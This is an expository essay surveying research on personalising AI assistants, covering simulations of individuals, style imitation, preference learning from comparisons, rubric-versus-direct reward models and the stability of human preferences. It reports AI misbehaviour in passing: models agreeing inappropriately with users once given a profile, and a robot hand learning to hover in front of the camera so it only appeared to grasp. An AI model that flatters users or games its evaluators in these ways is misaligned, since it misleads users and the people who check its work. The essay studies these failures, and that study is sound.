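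Agents that saw a person's actual choices in the same domain did better at this, especially when they picked everything at once. The same information made the results worse when the agent picked one item at a time and added each pick to the record before the next. Its lists were then narrower than people's own by about 0.9 standard deviations on psychological diversity and 1.4 on topical diversity. An agent that treats its own guesses as evidence of the user's taste will become more confident without gaining any new information about the user. A designer could avoid some of this by recording the agent's picks separately from the person's.

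### Predicting one person's answers

Measures of distinctiveness and diversity don't show whether an agent picked the right film. Studies that simulate individual people come closer, because they compare a model's answers with those of the person it is imitating.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the study's well-known 85% figure means the model matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. When the model had only demographic facts, the figure was about 70%.

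The researchers have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method gave the person's own answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes.

| Method | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
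| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts scored about one point higher than giving everybody the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer score and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The table also shows why a normalised figure like the famous 85% can mislead. On that scale the newest simulation scores 92%, but a method that ignores the individual scores 75%.

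Much less than two hours of interviewing would have been enough. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. When they replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so the model relied on what people said and hardly at all on how they said it. Participants stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. To make that inference, the model uses what it has learned from many people to interpret a fact about one, as it would with Professor Glotz's broken leg.

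The method failed to predict what participants did in games played for real money, where they decided how much to share with a partner or entrust to one. Simulations that used participants' interview and survey answers were no more accurate than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. People may describe their values accurately without revealing how they will act when money is involved.

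### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A larger set of tests gave a much more discouraging result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects. A "digital twin" is a language model with one person's answers in its context. In early tests, the twins predicted answers held back from them with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice.

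For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's actual answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
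|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from 500 answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, but their predictions correlated better with people's real answers. This can happen because correlation depends on predicting how people differ. Suppose two demographically similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. Their twins might predict 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order.

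A correlation of 0.20 is low even after allowing for noise in human answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which re-examined the twins, notes that unstable human answers limit how well any twin can match them. By a standard formula, if people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64, a perfect model of their stable opinions would correlate with one set of answers at $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$. Instability of that size would leave most of the gap between 0.20 and a perfect correlation unexplained.

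Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people the twins imitated. They describe this as too much shrinkage towards the base model. However, good predictions should vary somewhat less than the truth. If $r$ is the correlation between the predictions and the truth, the predictions with the smallest squared error have a spread of only $r$ times the true spread. At $r = 0.2$, twins that varied as much as people would give more extreme predictions than their information justified. The lack of variety is a serious fault in a simulated opinion poll, but for a single user the main problem is that the model learned so little from 500 answers.

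Park and colleagues also tested whether simulations of individuals agree more with a generic simulation than with the actual person. Simulations given only demographic facts did, matching the generic simulation on 75% of questions and the person on 61%. Simulations given the person's interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, at 73% of questions compared with 64% for the generic simulation.

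The two studies used different models, which could explain part of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5. But they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall. The difference in questions probably matters more. People who tell their life story for two hours say a lot about family, work, religion and politics, which the General Social Survey asks about. They are much less likely to mention anything relevant to hiring algorithms. The failure on the money games fits this explanation too. A model seems much better at working out what follows from things a person has told it than at predicting how she would behave in a new kind of situation.

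### Individuals and group stereotypes

A group label is an especially poor substitute for what a person says about herself. When Wang and colleagues asked their 2023 models what life is like for a person with impaired vision, the output was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision wrote in 18 of 24 comparisons. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name that suggests a person's race and gender, such as Darnell Pierre, reduced the problem for some groups but did not remove it.

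A short self-description may not be enough to avoid stereotyping. In Park and colleagues' newer tests, simulations built from a paragraph that people wrote about themselves agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 points. Simulations built from both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points. That margin is small for so much information, but it shows that current models can match the person more closely than the stereotype.

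Park and colleagues judged their simulations by recorded answers to surveys and tasks. *Identity from the Outside* points out that a good score on these measures doesn't show whether somebody close to the person could tell the simulation from the real person. For example, a simulated grandmother could answer every question about religion and taxes correctly and still call her granddaughter by a nickname the real grandmother would never use.

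### Imitating a person's writing

Writing style is a better test of such details, because an author's habits are hard to put into a survey. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers from leading American writing programmes with language models. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. At first the models worked from instructions and examples in their prompts. For 30 of the authors, the researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

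Readers compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often they chose the AI's.

| Readers and question | Instructions and examples | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

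The right-hand column gives the study's own estimates. The left-hand column is calculated from its odds ratios of 0.16, 0.13, 1.06 and 1.82. Each ratio equals $(p/(1-p))^2$, where $p$ is the proportion of times readers choose the AI's text.

Fine-tuning therefore turned a clear loss among expert readers into a clear win on style and a narrower win on quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal. Fine-tuning seems to have helped partly by removing habits that come from the assistant rather than the author, especially clichés. An AI-text detector caught 97% of the excerpts written from instructions but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models.

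This is strong evidence against the idea that a model trained on many people's writing can produce only an average style. The prompted models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since replaced, so newer models may need less help. The fine-tuned model beat other people's imitations, but readers never had to tell an imitation from the author's own work, and none of the 50 authors judged whether it had caught their voice. Han Kang, for example, might notice mistakes in style that a reader of her translated novels would miss.

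Imitating an ordinary person is harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models a few samples of someone's writing and a summary of what a new text should say, then tested whether the output matched that person's style. The models struggled across more than 400 everyday authors. Unlike the models trained to imitate famous authors, these had only a few samples and no extra training. Models that were only prompted also failed to imitate famous authors, which suggests that the lack of training matters a good deal.

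Fine-tuning worked about as well for authors with short collected works as for those with long ones, and the median cost of fine-tuning and generating text was only $81 per author. But at the study's price of $25 per million tokens, even the cheapest author required nearly a million tokens of training, and few people leave that much writing behind. The base model's pretraining data also probably included the famous authors' books and criticism of them, but it included nothing by the grandmother. These results therefore don't establish that fine-tuning would work if the granddaughter has a shoebox of 40 letters.

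She might not want it to. After the experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, many of the writers who learned that they had preferred the AI's text argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. This is a reasonable view of a eulogy, though it may sound like resentment at losing when applied to a novel.

### When a profile makes a model too agreeable

A system can also use information about a user to tell her what she wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, or endorsing a claim or judgment that calls for correction or doubt. By this definition, leaving out consolation because the granddaughter dislikes it isn't sycophancy, since her preference is genuine. But suppose she asks whether it is fair for the eulogy to blame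 her uncle for her grandmother's lonely last years. An assistant with a note that the two don't speak might say yes when it should ask what her uncle would say.

Researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They tested 14 models on these messages, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

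Adding the user's profile to the context raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible. Past conversations had a smaller effect. Without a profile, a long conversation with an invented user raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if the conversation was with someone other than the current user. A conversation of the same length about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points. Placing that science conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect to about 4 points.

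These figures show that the same model disagrees less often when it has a description of the person it is answering. They don't measure how often real users get flattered, because the people are invented and the messages are written to provoke agreement. A model grader scored the answers, but in a check on 299 examples it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

Human raters seem to contribute less to AI's inappropriate agreement with users than critics often assume. In three large sets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for answers that validate the user, often in cases where the user was right. In one set, the preferred answer was more validating in 15.8% of pairs and less validating in 14.3%. Instructions to model judges can also contribute somewhat. When the researchers asked a model to write a marking scheme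 for "supportiveness", the scheme penalised answers that challenged the user's position. They then tested 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to have this effect. A small model trained to follow marking schemes for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for schemes that favoured the opposite values.

One remedy, similar to what Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, is to withhold the profile when a question calls for correction or honest disagreement. The assistant could use the note about the uncle to leave him off a list of speakers, then ignore it when judging whether the accusation is fair. But this requires a system that can tell when a personal fact should affect an answer, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, models without special training classified such facts as relevant at least twice as often as people did.

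## Learning preferences that people cannot put into words

The granddaughter can write "no consolation" in her profile, but she may also reject a draft because it sounds wrong and be unable to say why. Such a preference is tacit and shows only in her choices. Polanyi wrote of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but can rarely explain how.

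The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes two sources of tacit knowledge. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, comes from the body, and an individual can have it without being able to explain it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. The villagers' sense of when a funeral speaker has said enough is probably of this kind. Collins and Martin Kusch give the example of writing a genuine love letter, which no fixed rule covers because people keep changing what counts as genuine.

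If people can't describe such preferences, a system might still learn them from what people choose.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught backflips to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. Most people recognise a backflip when they see one. Hardly anyone could specify the force on each joint at each moment, and nobody could demonstrate the movement with Hopper's body. The training repeated four steps:

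1. Hopper moves, at first at random, and the computer saves short clips.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns scores that explain the person's choices so far, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as preference training for assistants.
4. An algorithm adjusts Hopper's movements to earn higher scores.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. At one bit per choice, the comparisons contained no more information than a text message of about 110 characters. This was enough because the person only had to choose between movements, while the algorithm found the movements through about 70 hours of simulated practice.

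The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes the formula, which is roughly

$$\text{reward} = \text{backward roll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{joint effort} + 0.05\,\text{backward slide})$$

This also produced a backflip, but they found it "a lot less elegant". That was their impression, not a measurement, and the learned backflip had an advantage because they had made the 900 comparisons used to train it.

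Anyone can ask for a backflip in a single word, so it isn't quite an example of what Polanyi meant. The difficulty was turning that word into a formula about positions and speeds. Similarly, the hand-written reward for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, already included a bonus for staying upright, but Ant learned better from people who had been told to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". So a preference can get lost when people put a judgment into words, and again when they turn the words into a program.

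Learning from choices has its own limits. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons, but only with a reward model that took earlier moments into account. One that scored each moment separately failed because it couldn't count rotations. The person's judgment can also be wrong. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

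### Programs, stated criteria and direct training

In October 2026, Spangher, Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on a much larger scale in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. It has 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which papers a conference accepted or which jokes got the most upvotes. The researchers collected judgments that people had already made instead of asking anyone to rate texts. Only about 16 million of these judgments are separate recorded decisions, and the rest come from totals such as vote counts.

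They compared three kinds of predictor:

- **Programs** check things a computer can test, such as whether a code change passes its tests.
- **Stated criteria** add descriptions in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and a trained model combines these scores with the programs' results.
- **Direct training** fine-tunes a language model with 8 billion parameters on the texts and people's choices. One version also sees the criterion scores, and the study uses whichever version predicts better.

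The measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly picked winner above a randomly picked loser. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The articulability gap is how much better the directly trained model predicts choices than the model restricted to stated criteria:

$$\text{articulability gap} = \text{AUC}_{\text{direct}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}$$

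One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a suggested idea. The predictors have to distinguish stories with many upvotes from those with few.

| Predictor | AUC | Above chance | Share of the direct model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 0.109 | 37% |
| Programs and stated criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 | 57% |
| Direct training | 0.792 | 0.292 | 100% |

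The gap is 0.127, so the criteria miss about 43% of what the direct model can predict.

Two people read texts with large gaps and described what the texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. They could name these qualities in ordinary words but often found it difficult to describe them further. The gap therefore measures what a language model can't score from a description, which isn't quite the same as what people can't put into words.

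### Which judgments are hardest to describe

The table shows the average share of predictable preference that the stated criteria missed, over 19 tasks that Spangher and colleagues examined more closely.

| Field | Tasks | Average share missed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3 | 39% | 36–42% |
| Fiction | 2 | 39% | 34–43% |
| Humour | 3 | 15% | 13–19% |
| Code | 4 | 14% | 8–28% |
| Public comments on US regulations | 2 | 14% | 12–15% |
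| Mathematics | 4 | 12% | 5–26% |
| Press releases | 1 | 11% | – |

Criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal captured about 85% of what the direct model could predict about upvotes for jokes. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to describe.

The figure for fiction comes from two tasks in which crowds of readers judged the stories. The researchers found no gap on an editors' best-of list. Across 28 tasks, experts' selections were the easiest to capture in words and crowd votes the hardest. Editors may have to defend their choices, which could favour reasons they can state, while voters don't have to explain theirs.

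The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment (a rank correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but acknowledge that the number of judges mostly reflects the type of judgment, since one person accepts an answer to their own question while a crowd upvotes a story. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Conference papers have about four reviewers each and a gap of 39%, while joke upvotes come from a large crowd and have a gap of 15%.

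Another pattern, noticed only after the results were in, may matter more for a eulogy. The criteria missed 30% on average for whole compositions, such as stories and papers, but only 13% for texts such as answers to a question or comments on a proposed rule.

The gap affects which text a system would pick. In groups of texts where people had chosen one over the others, the direct model's top pick did better than the criteria's in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two picks differed and one was the text people had chosen, the direct model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria for paper citations, 2.1 times as often for paper acceptance and 1.5 times as often for story upvotes. For stories, the direct model was right in about 60% of these cases.

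### Could better criteria close the gap?

The researchers may have missed the right criteria, though they searched for them with four automated methods. On the story task, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the AUC seemed to be levelling off at about 0.668.

They also estimated the value of the criteria they had missed, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by $G$, and a share $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should together add no more than about

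$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and half of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should together add at most another 0.004. This assumes that the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first. On the story task, a single overlooked criterion would have to add at least 22 times as much as the best round of searching did to close the gap. But on four other tasks, including one on which news stories were most read on the BBC's site, the undiscovered criteria could close the gap entirely.

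The language model that scored the criteria could also have been too weak. Five judges gave AUCs between 0.619 and 0.660 on the story task. The researchers estimated that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 on any task, and better instructions at most 0.05. Both improvements together would still leave about a third of the story gap. But the estimate for an ideal judge is an extrapolation, because none of the judges was a leading model. The researchers also didn't ask experts to write criteria, and an experienced fiction editor might have found some that the search missed.

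Conversely, the direct model may have learned cues unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a joke. The researchers looked for such cues and removed their influence in several ways. In the strictest test, they statistically removed the part of the model's score that a list of suspicious cues could predict. On the story task, which used 70 cues, this lowered the direct model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. It still beat the criteria, but by about 0.07 instead of 0.127.

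The direct model stayed ahead of the criteria on only 3 of the 13 tasks in this test. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten uninformative, because the subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a cue. If longer stories tend to be better, for example, removing the effect of length also removes some of the quality. This is fair, but it leaves the size of most of the gaps uncertain. The evidence that direct training learns something the criteria miss is strongest for story upvotes and paper citations.

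Knowledge of other papers seems to explain part of the gap for citations. Giving the criteria model information about how similar papers had done closed 46% of it. A judge that reads one abstract at a time can't easily tell whether the idea is new or already common. The same addition did not narrow the gap for jokes.

Researchers used stated criteria to predict which posts moderators had removed or kept in four Reddit communities, including one for horror stories and one for books. With one set of weights for all four communities, the AUC was only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for direct training. With separate weights for each community, it rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what had seemed impossible to state was therefore disagreement between communities about which criteria mattered. Separate models didn't help in eight other tasks where the researchers tried a similar approach. Still,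 a village's taste in eulogies might seem impossible to describe only because a shared rubric gives the village's criteria the wrong weights.

### Shared taste and one person's taste

Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out a number of other explanations, and what remains is whatever the trained model can predict and the criteria can't. Their equation for a preference also limits what the study can show about individuals:

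$$\text{preference} = \text{programs} + \text{stated criteria} + \text{articulability gap} + \text{noise and personal preference}$$

The last term combines personal taste with random error. If a reader upvotes a story because the narrator sounds like his late brother, his reason goes into that term. The study therefore supports the claim that a model can learn unspoken tastes that many people share, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn one person's. A model trained on thousands of readers' reactions to eulogies might learn what mourners find moving and still be wrong about what would move the granddaughter.

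Getting enough data from one person would also be hard, because few people will ever judge thousands of eulogies, or even emails. For two tasks that involved predicting which answers earned a bounty on question-and-answer sites, the researchers retrained the direct model on fractions of the data. With an eighth of the data, roughly 2,400 answers, direct training had no detectable advantage over the criteria once they had accounted for irrelevant cues. A small advantage appeared only with more data. The gap between direct training and the criteria was small on these tasks to begin with, so a stronger unspoken taste might be detectable with fewer answers.

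Low-rank reward models need far fewer choices, but they wouldn't help with an unspoken taste that is hers alone.

The experiments on famous authors are somewhat encouraging, because fine-tuning captured features of one person's writing that prompts failed to convey. But the experiments tested how well a model could imitate an author's writing, not whether it could predict what the author would like.

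A direct test would need several hundred choices from each of many people. For each person, researchers could use some of the choices to search for the best stated criteria, train another model on the same ones, and compare how well the two predict the rest. They should also ask people to repeat some choices, since a preference that changes from week to week would look like noise in both models.

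### What written rubrics leave out

The gap between what people prefer and what they can put into words matters for how developers train assistants. Developers can write down general principles, often called a constitution, or a marking scheme for a task, called a rubric, instead of collecting human comparisons. A language model then scores answers against the text, and training rewards high scores. This is cheaper than asking people, and anyone can read a rubric and object to it, whereas a reward model trained on people's choices may have learned a prejudice that nobody notices. But a quality that the rubric leaves out earns no reward unless it tends to occur with one that the rubric includes.

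Spangher and colleagues tested the effect by having three language models write 18 responses to each prompt, then adding human-written responses. The criteria model and the direct model each ranked the whole pool. On average, the direct model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response was only at about the 60th percentile of the direct model's. This suggests that the direct model captures most of what the criteria reward, but the criteria miss some of what the direct model rewards.

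Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria-based model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the direct model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For one prompt, which asked for a story about a necromancer, the criteria-based model ranked highest of 22 stories a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it received full marks for escalation and payoff and zero for voice. The direct model ranked highest a first-person account with no dialogue, which received zero for escalation and payoff and full marks for voice. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth.

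Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. They conclude that the more a system emphasises stated criteria, the more unstated preference it loses. Their experiment supports only a weaker claim. The 60th percentile is still above the middle, so picking stories by the criteria improved them less than it could have but didn't make them worse. The researchers didn't ask people which of the generated stories they preferred, or train an assistant on either model's scores.

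Training could have a larger effect than picking the best of about 20 texts. The researchers cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that pursuing an incomplete goal can leave people worse off than not pursuing it at all. This can happen when the stated and unstated qualities compete for limited space. Suppose a rubric gives marks for each memory in a 500-word eulogy. One or two more memories may improve it, but an assistant trained hard on this rubric would cram in a dozen and leave no room for the pauses that make the speech bearable.

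For tasks where the gap is small, a good rubric probably captures most of what people prefer. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap first and relying less on written criteria where it is large. For those tasks, developers could train on people's real choices or leave the decision to a person.

### Drawing out one person's preferences

Some preferences go unstated only because nobody asked, and an assistant can bring these out with questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that generates questions about people's taste in films. The questions start with broad topics such as genre and decade, move on to directors and visual style, and finish with details such as special effects and atmosphere. Someone who wouldn't think to mention atmosphere may still have a clear answer when asked about it.

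Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses a language model to interview people about what they want. The model can ask open questions, or invent borderline cases and ask the person to judge each one. In tests, the interviews often gave more useful information than instructions people wrote themselves, and raised considerations they hadn't thought of beforehand. The tests used GPT-4, and newer models may well ask better questions.

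Questions work less well for a preference that the user can't describe. One comparison method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) has an assistant ask one question at a time, with options such as "brief/moderate/detailed". The assistant then writes a profile that gives each preference a name and a score from 1 to 5, and leaves out anything the user says she has no strong preference about. The granddaughter might well say she has no strong preference about sentence rhythm, although she would immediately reject a draft with the wrong rhythm.

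Comparisons let a person show what she likes without having a name for it. The assistant could write the same paragraph twice, once in short sentences and once in long ones, and ask which she prefers. To find informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of a person's choices and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. If the three models give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that she prefers the short sentences, her answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 50%, she may simply not care, and the assistant would learn little from her answer.

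Choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random on some of their tasks. They call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation, so a better one might have helped. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever. Similarly, an assistant that learned the granddaughter's taste only from its clumsy first drafts might fail to predict which of two good drafts she would prefer.

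Spangher and colleagues also argue that people who know someone is studying their choices tend to choose for reasons they can state. If so, asking people to compare texts may miss some of the tacit preferences the comparisons are meant to find. This is one reason the researchers prefer judgments that people make in everyday life.

For one person, such judgments include the changes she makes to a draft. Suppose the assistant writes "her kindness lit up every room", and the granddaughter replaces it with "she kept the stove going all night when we were ill". Each edit shows that she prefers her version to the assistant's, so the system gets a comparison without any extra work from her. An edit can also contain more information than a choice between two drafts, because she might write something the assistant would never have offered.

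CIPHER, a method from 2024, learns from a user's edits by having a language model guess the preference behind them and write it down. When a similar task comes up, the system adds the relevant descriptions to the model's context. In tests on summaries and emails, this reduced the amount of editing that simulated users needed to do. A language model played these users by following written preferences, so the tests couldn't show whether the method works for preferences that nobody can write down. Turning each edit into a description may also lose the part of the preference that is hardest to describe.

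DITTO, also from 2024, skips the description and changes the model's weights. The user supplies fewer than ten examples of her own writing, and training treats each one as better than anything the model writes for the same request. The DITTO paper reports that, across benchmarks and a study with 16 people, the method's texts won comparisons 19 percentage points more often on average than texts from prompting with examples, ordinary fine-tuning and similar methods. The study was small and the models are now old, but the results suggest that a few examples can teach a model something about one person's style.

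Edits and examples can still mislead a system. The granddaughter may have cut the sentence about kindness because she found it sentimental, because it was too long, or because her grandmother wasn't especially kind. The assistant could ask her why, though she might not know. It could also try a short, unsentimental sentence about kindness in the next draft and see whether she cuts that too.

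## Whether there is a stable preference to learn

The granddaughter might cut the sentence about kindness on Monday and keep it on Tuesday. Showing her more drafts might not reveal why, because there may be no lasting preference behind the cut. Profiles, reward models and stated criteria are based on the assumption that people have preferences before anyone asks. Political scientists and psychologists have doubted this assumption since the 1960s.

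### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, many people changed sides from one interview to the next. He suggested that some people had a fixed opinion, while the rest had none and answered as if they were tossing a coin. Researchers call the second group's answers non-attitudes.

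This model makes a testable prediction. Suppose that 40 of 100 people have a fixed view on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and the other 60 answer by coin toss at each interview. About 30 of the 60 will change sides between the first two interviews, and the other 30 will repeat their answer by chance, so 70 people will look consistent. At the third interview, about 55 of those 70, or 79%, should repeat their answer again: all 40 with fixed views and about 15 of the others. The 30 who changed sides earlier should split evenly, whatever they said the second time. The model predicted the correlations between interviews almost perfectly for the actual question about power and housing. It came close on the other questions, and a small amount of real opinion change could explain the difference.

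Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions can produce the same switching. Someone who wants private power companies but public housing has two clear opinions but can't give both in one answer. Once Achen allowed for unreliable questions, most people's opinions looked fairly stable. So when someone's answers are inconsistent, they may need a better question, or they may have no opinion to report.

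### Preferences that people build while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. His best-known evidence comes from bets. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 10% chance of $90, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

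The same could happen with eulogies. The granddaughter might choose the plain draft to read aloud but score the ornate one higher when rating the writing in an app. Both answers would be sincere, but a system that learned only from her ratings would write an ornate eulogy, which she wouldn't choose to read aloud.

A preference that depends on the occasion can still be useful. If a user picks the draft with short sentences three times out of four, a reward model can learn a weak preference for short sentences. But if she always picks whichever draft comes first, her choices don't show what kind of writing she prefers.

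### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how well people keep track of their own choices. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. On three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

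After the researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked, 354 switches remained. Participants noticed 13% of them at the time, and at most 26% when everything they reported afterwards is counted, including doubtful cases. People who could take as long as they liked noticed more often, but switches between less similar faces were no easier to notice. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

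Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the face they hadn't chosen had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde might praise her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen. Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and switched choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found this "choice blindness" for the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

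People in the experiment may still have had a slight preference when they pointed, then lost track of it within seconds. Nothing was at stake, and Johansson and colleagues expected most people to catch the switch if told to look for it. The granddaughter would surely notice a wrong nickname. The result is more worrying when an assistant asks her why she cut a sentence and stores her answer, because she may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the cut.

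People may also come to prefer something because they believe they chose it. In older studies, people rated some paintings, chose between two with similar ratings and then rated them all again. The chosen painting's rating tended to rise. But someone who picks painting A over painting B probably liked A slightly more all along, so A's rating could rise without any change in taste. Johansson et al. (2013) avoided this problem by switching faces again. When the experimenter led participants to believe they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, they were more likely to choose it later. Similarly, if an assistant tells a woman "I kept the warm ending, as you prefer", she could come to prefer it even if she never had before.

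### Checking what raters' answers contain

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these doubts to AI training in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. The paper sorts raters' responses into four kinds. Each example in the table gives one person's scores, out of 100, for the same reply.

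| Kind of response | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The task confuses the rater, or attention lapses | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
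| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

Developers can test a rater's consistency by asking the same question later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing the rater's answers to different questions about the same value. But if one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another consistently takes it to mean kind, none of these tests would reveal the difference.

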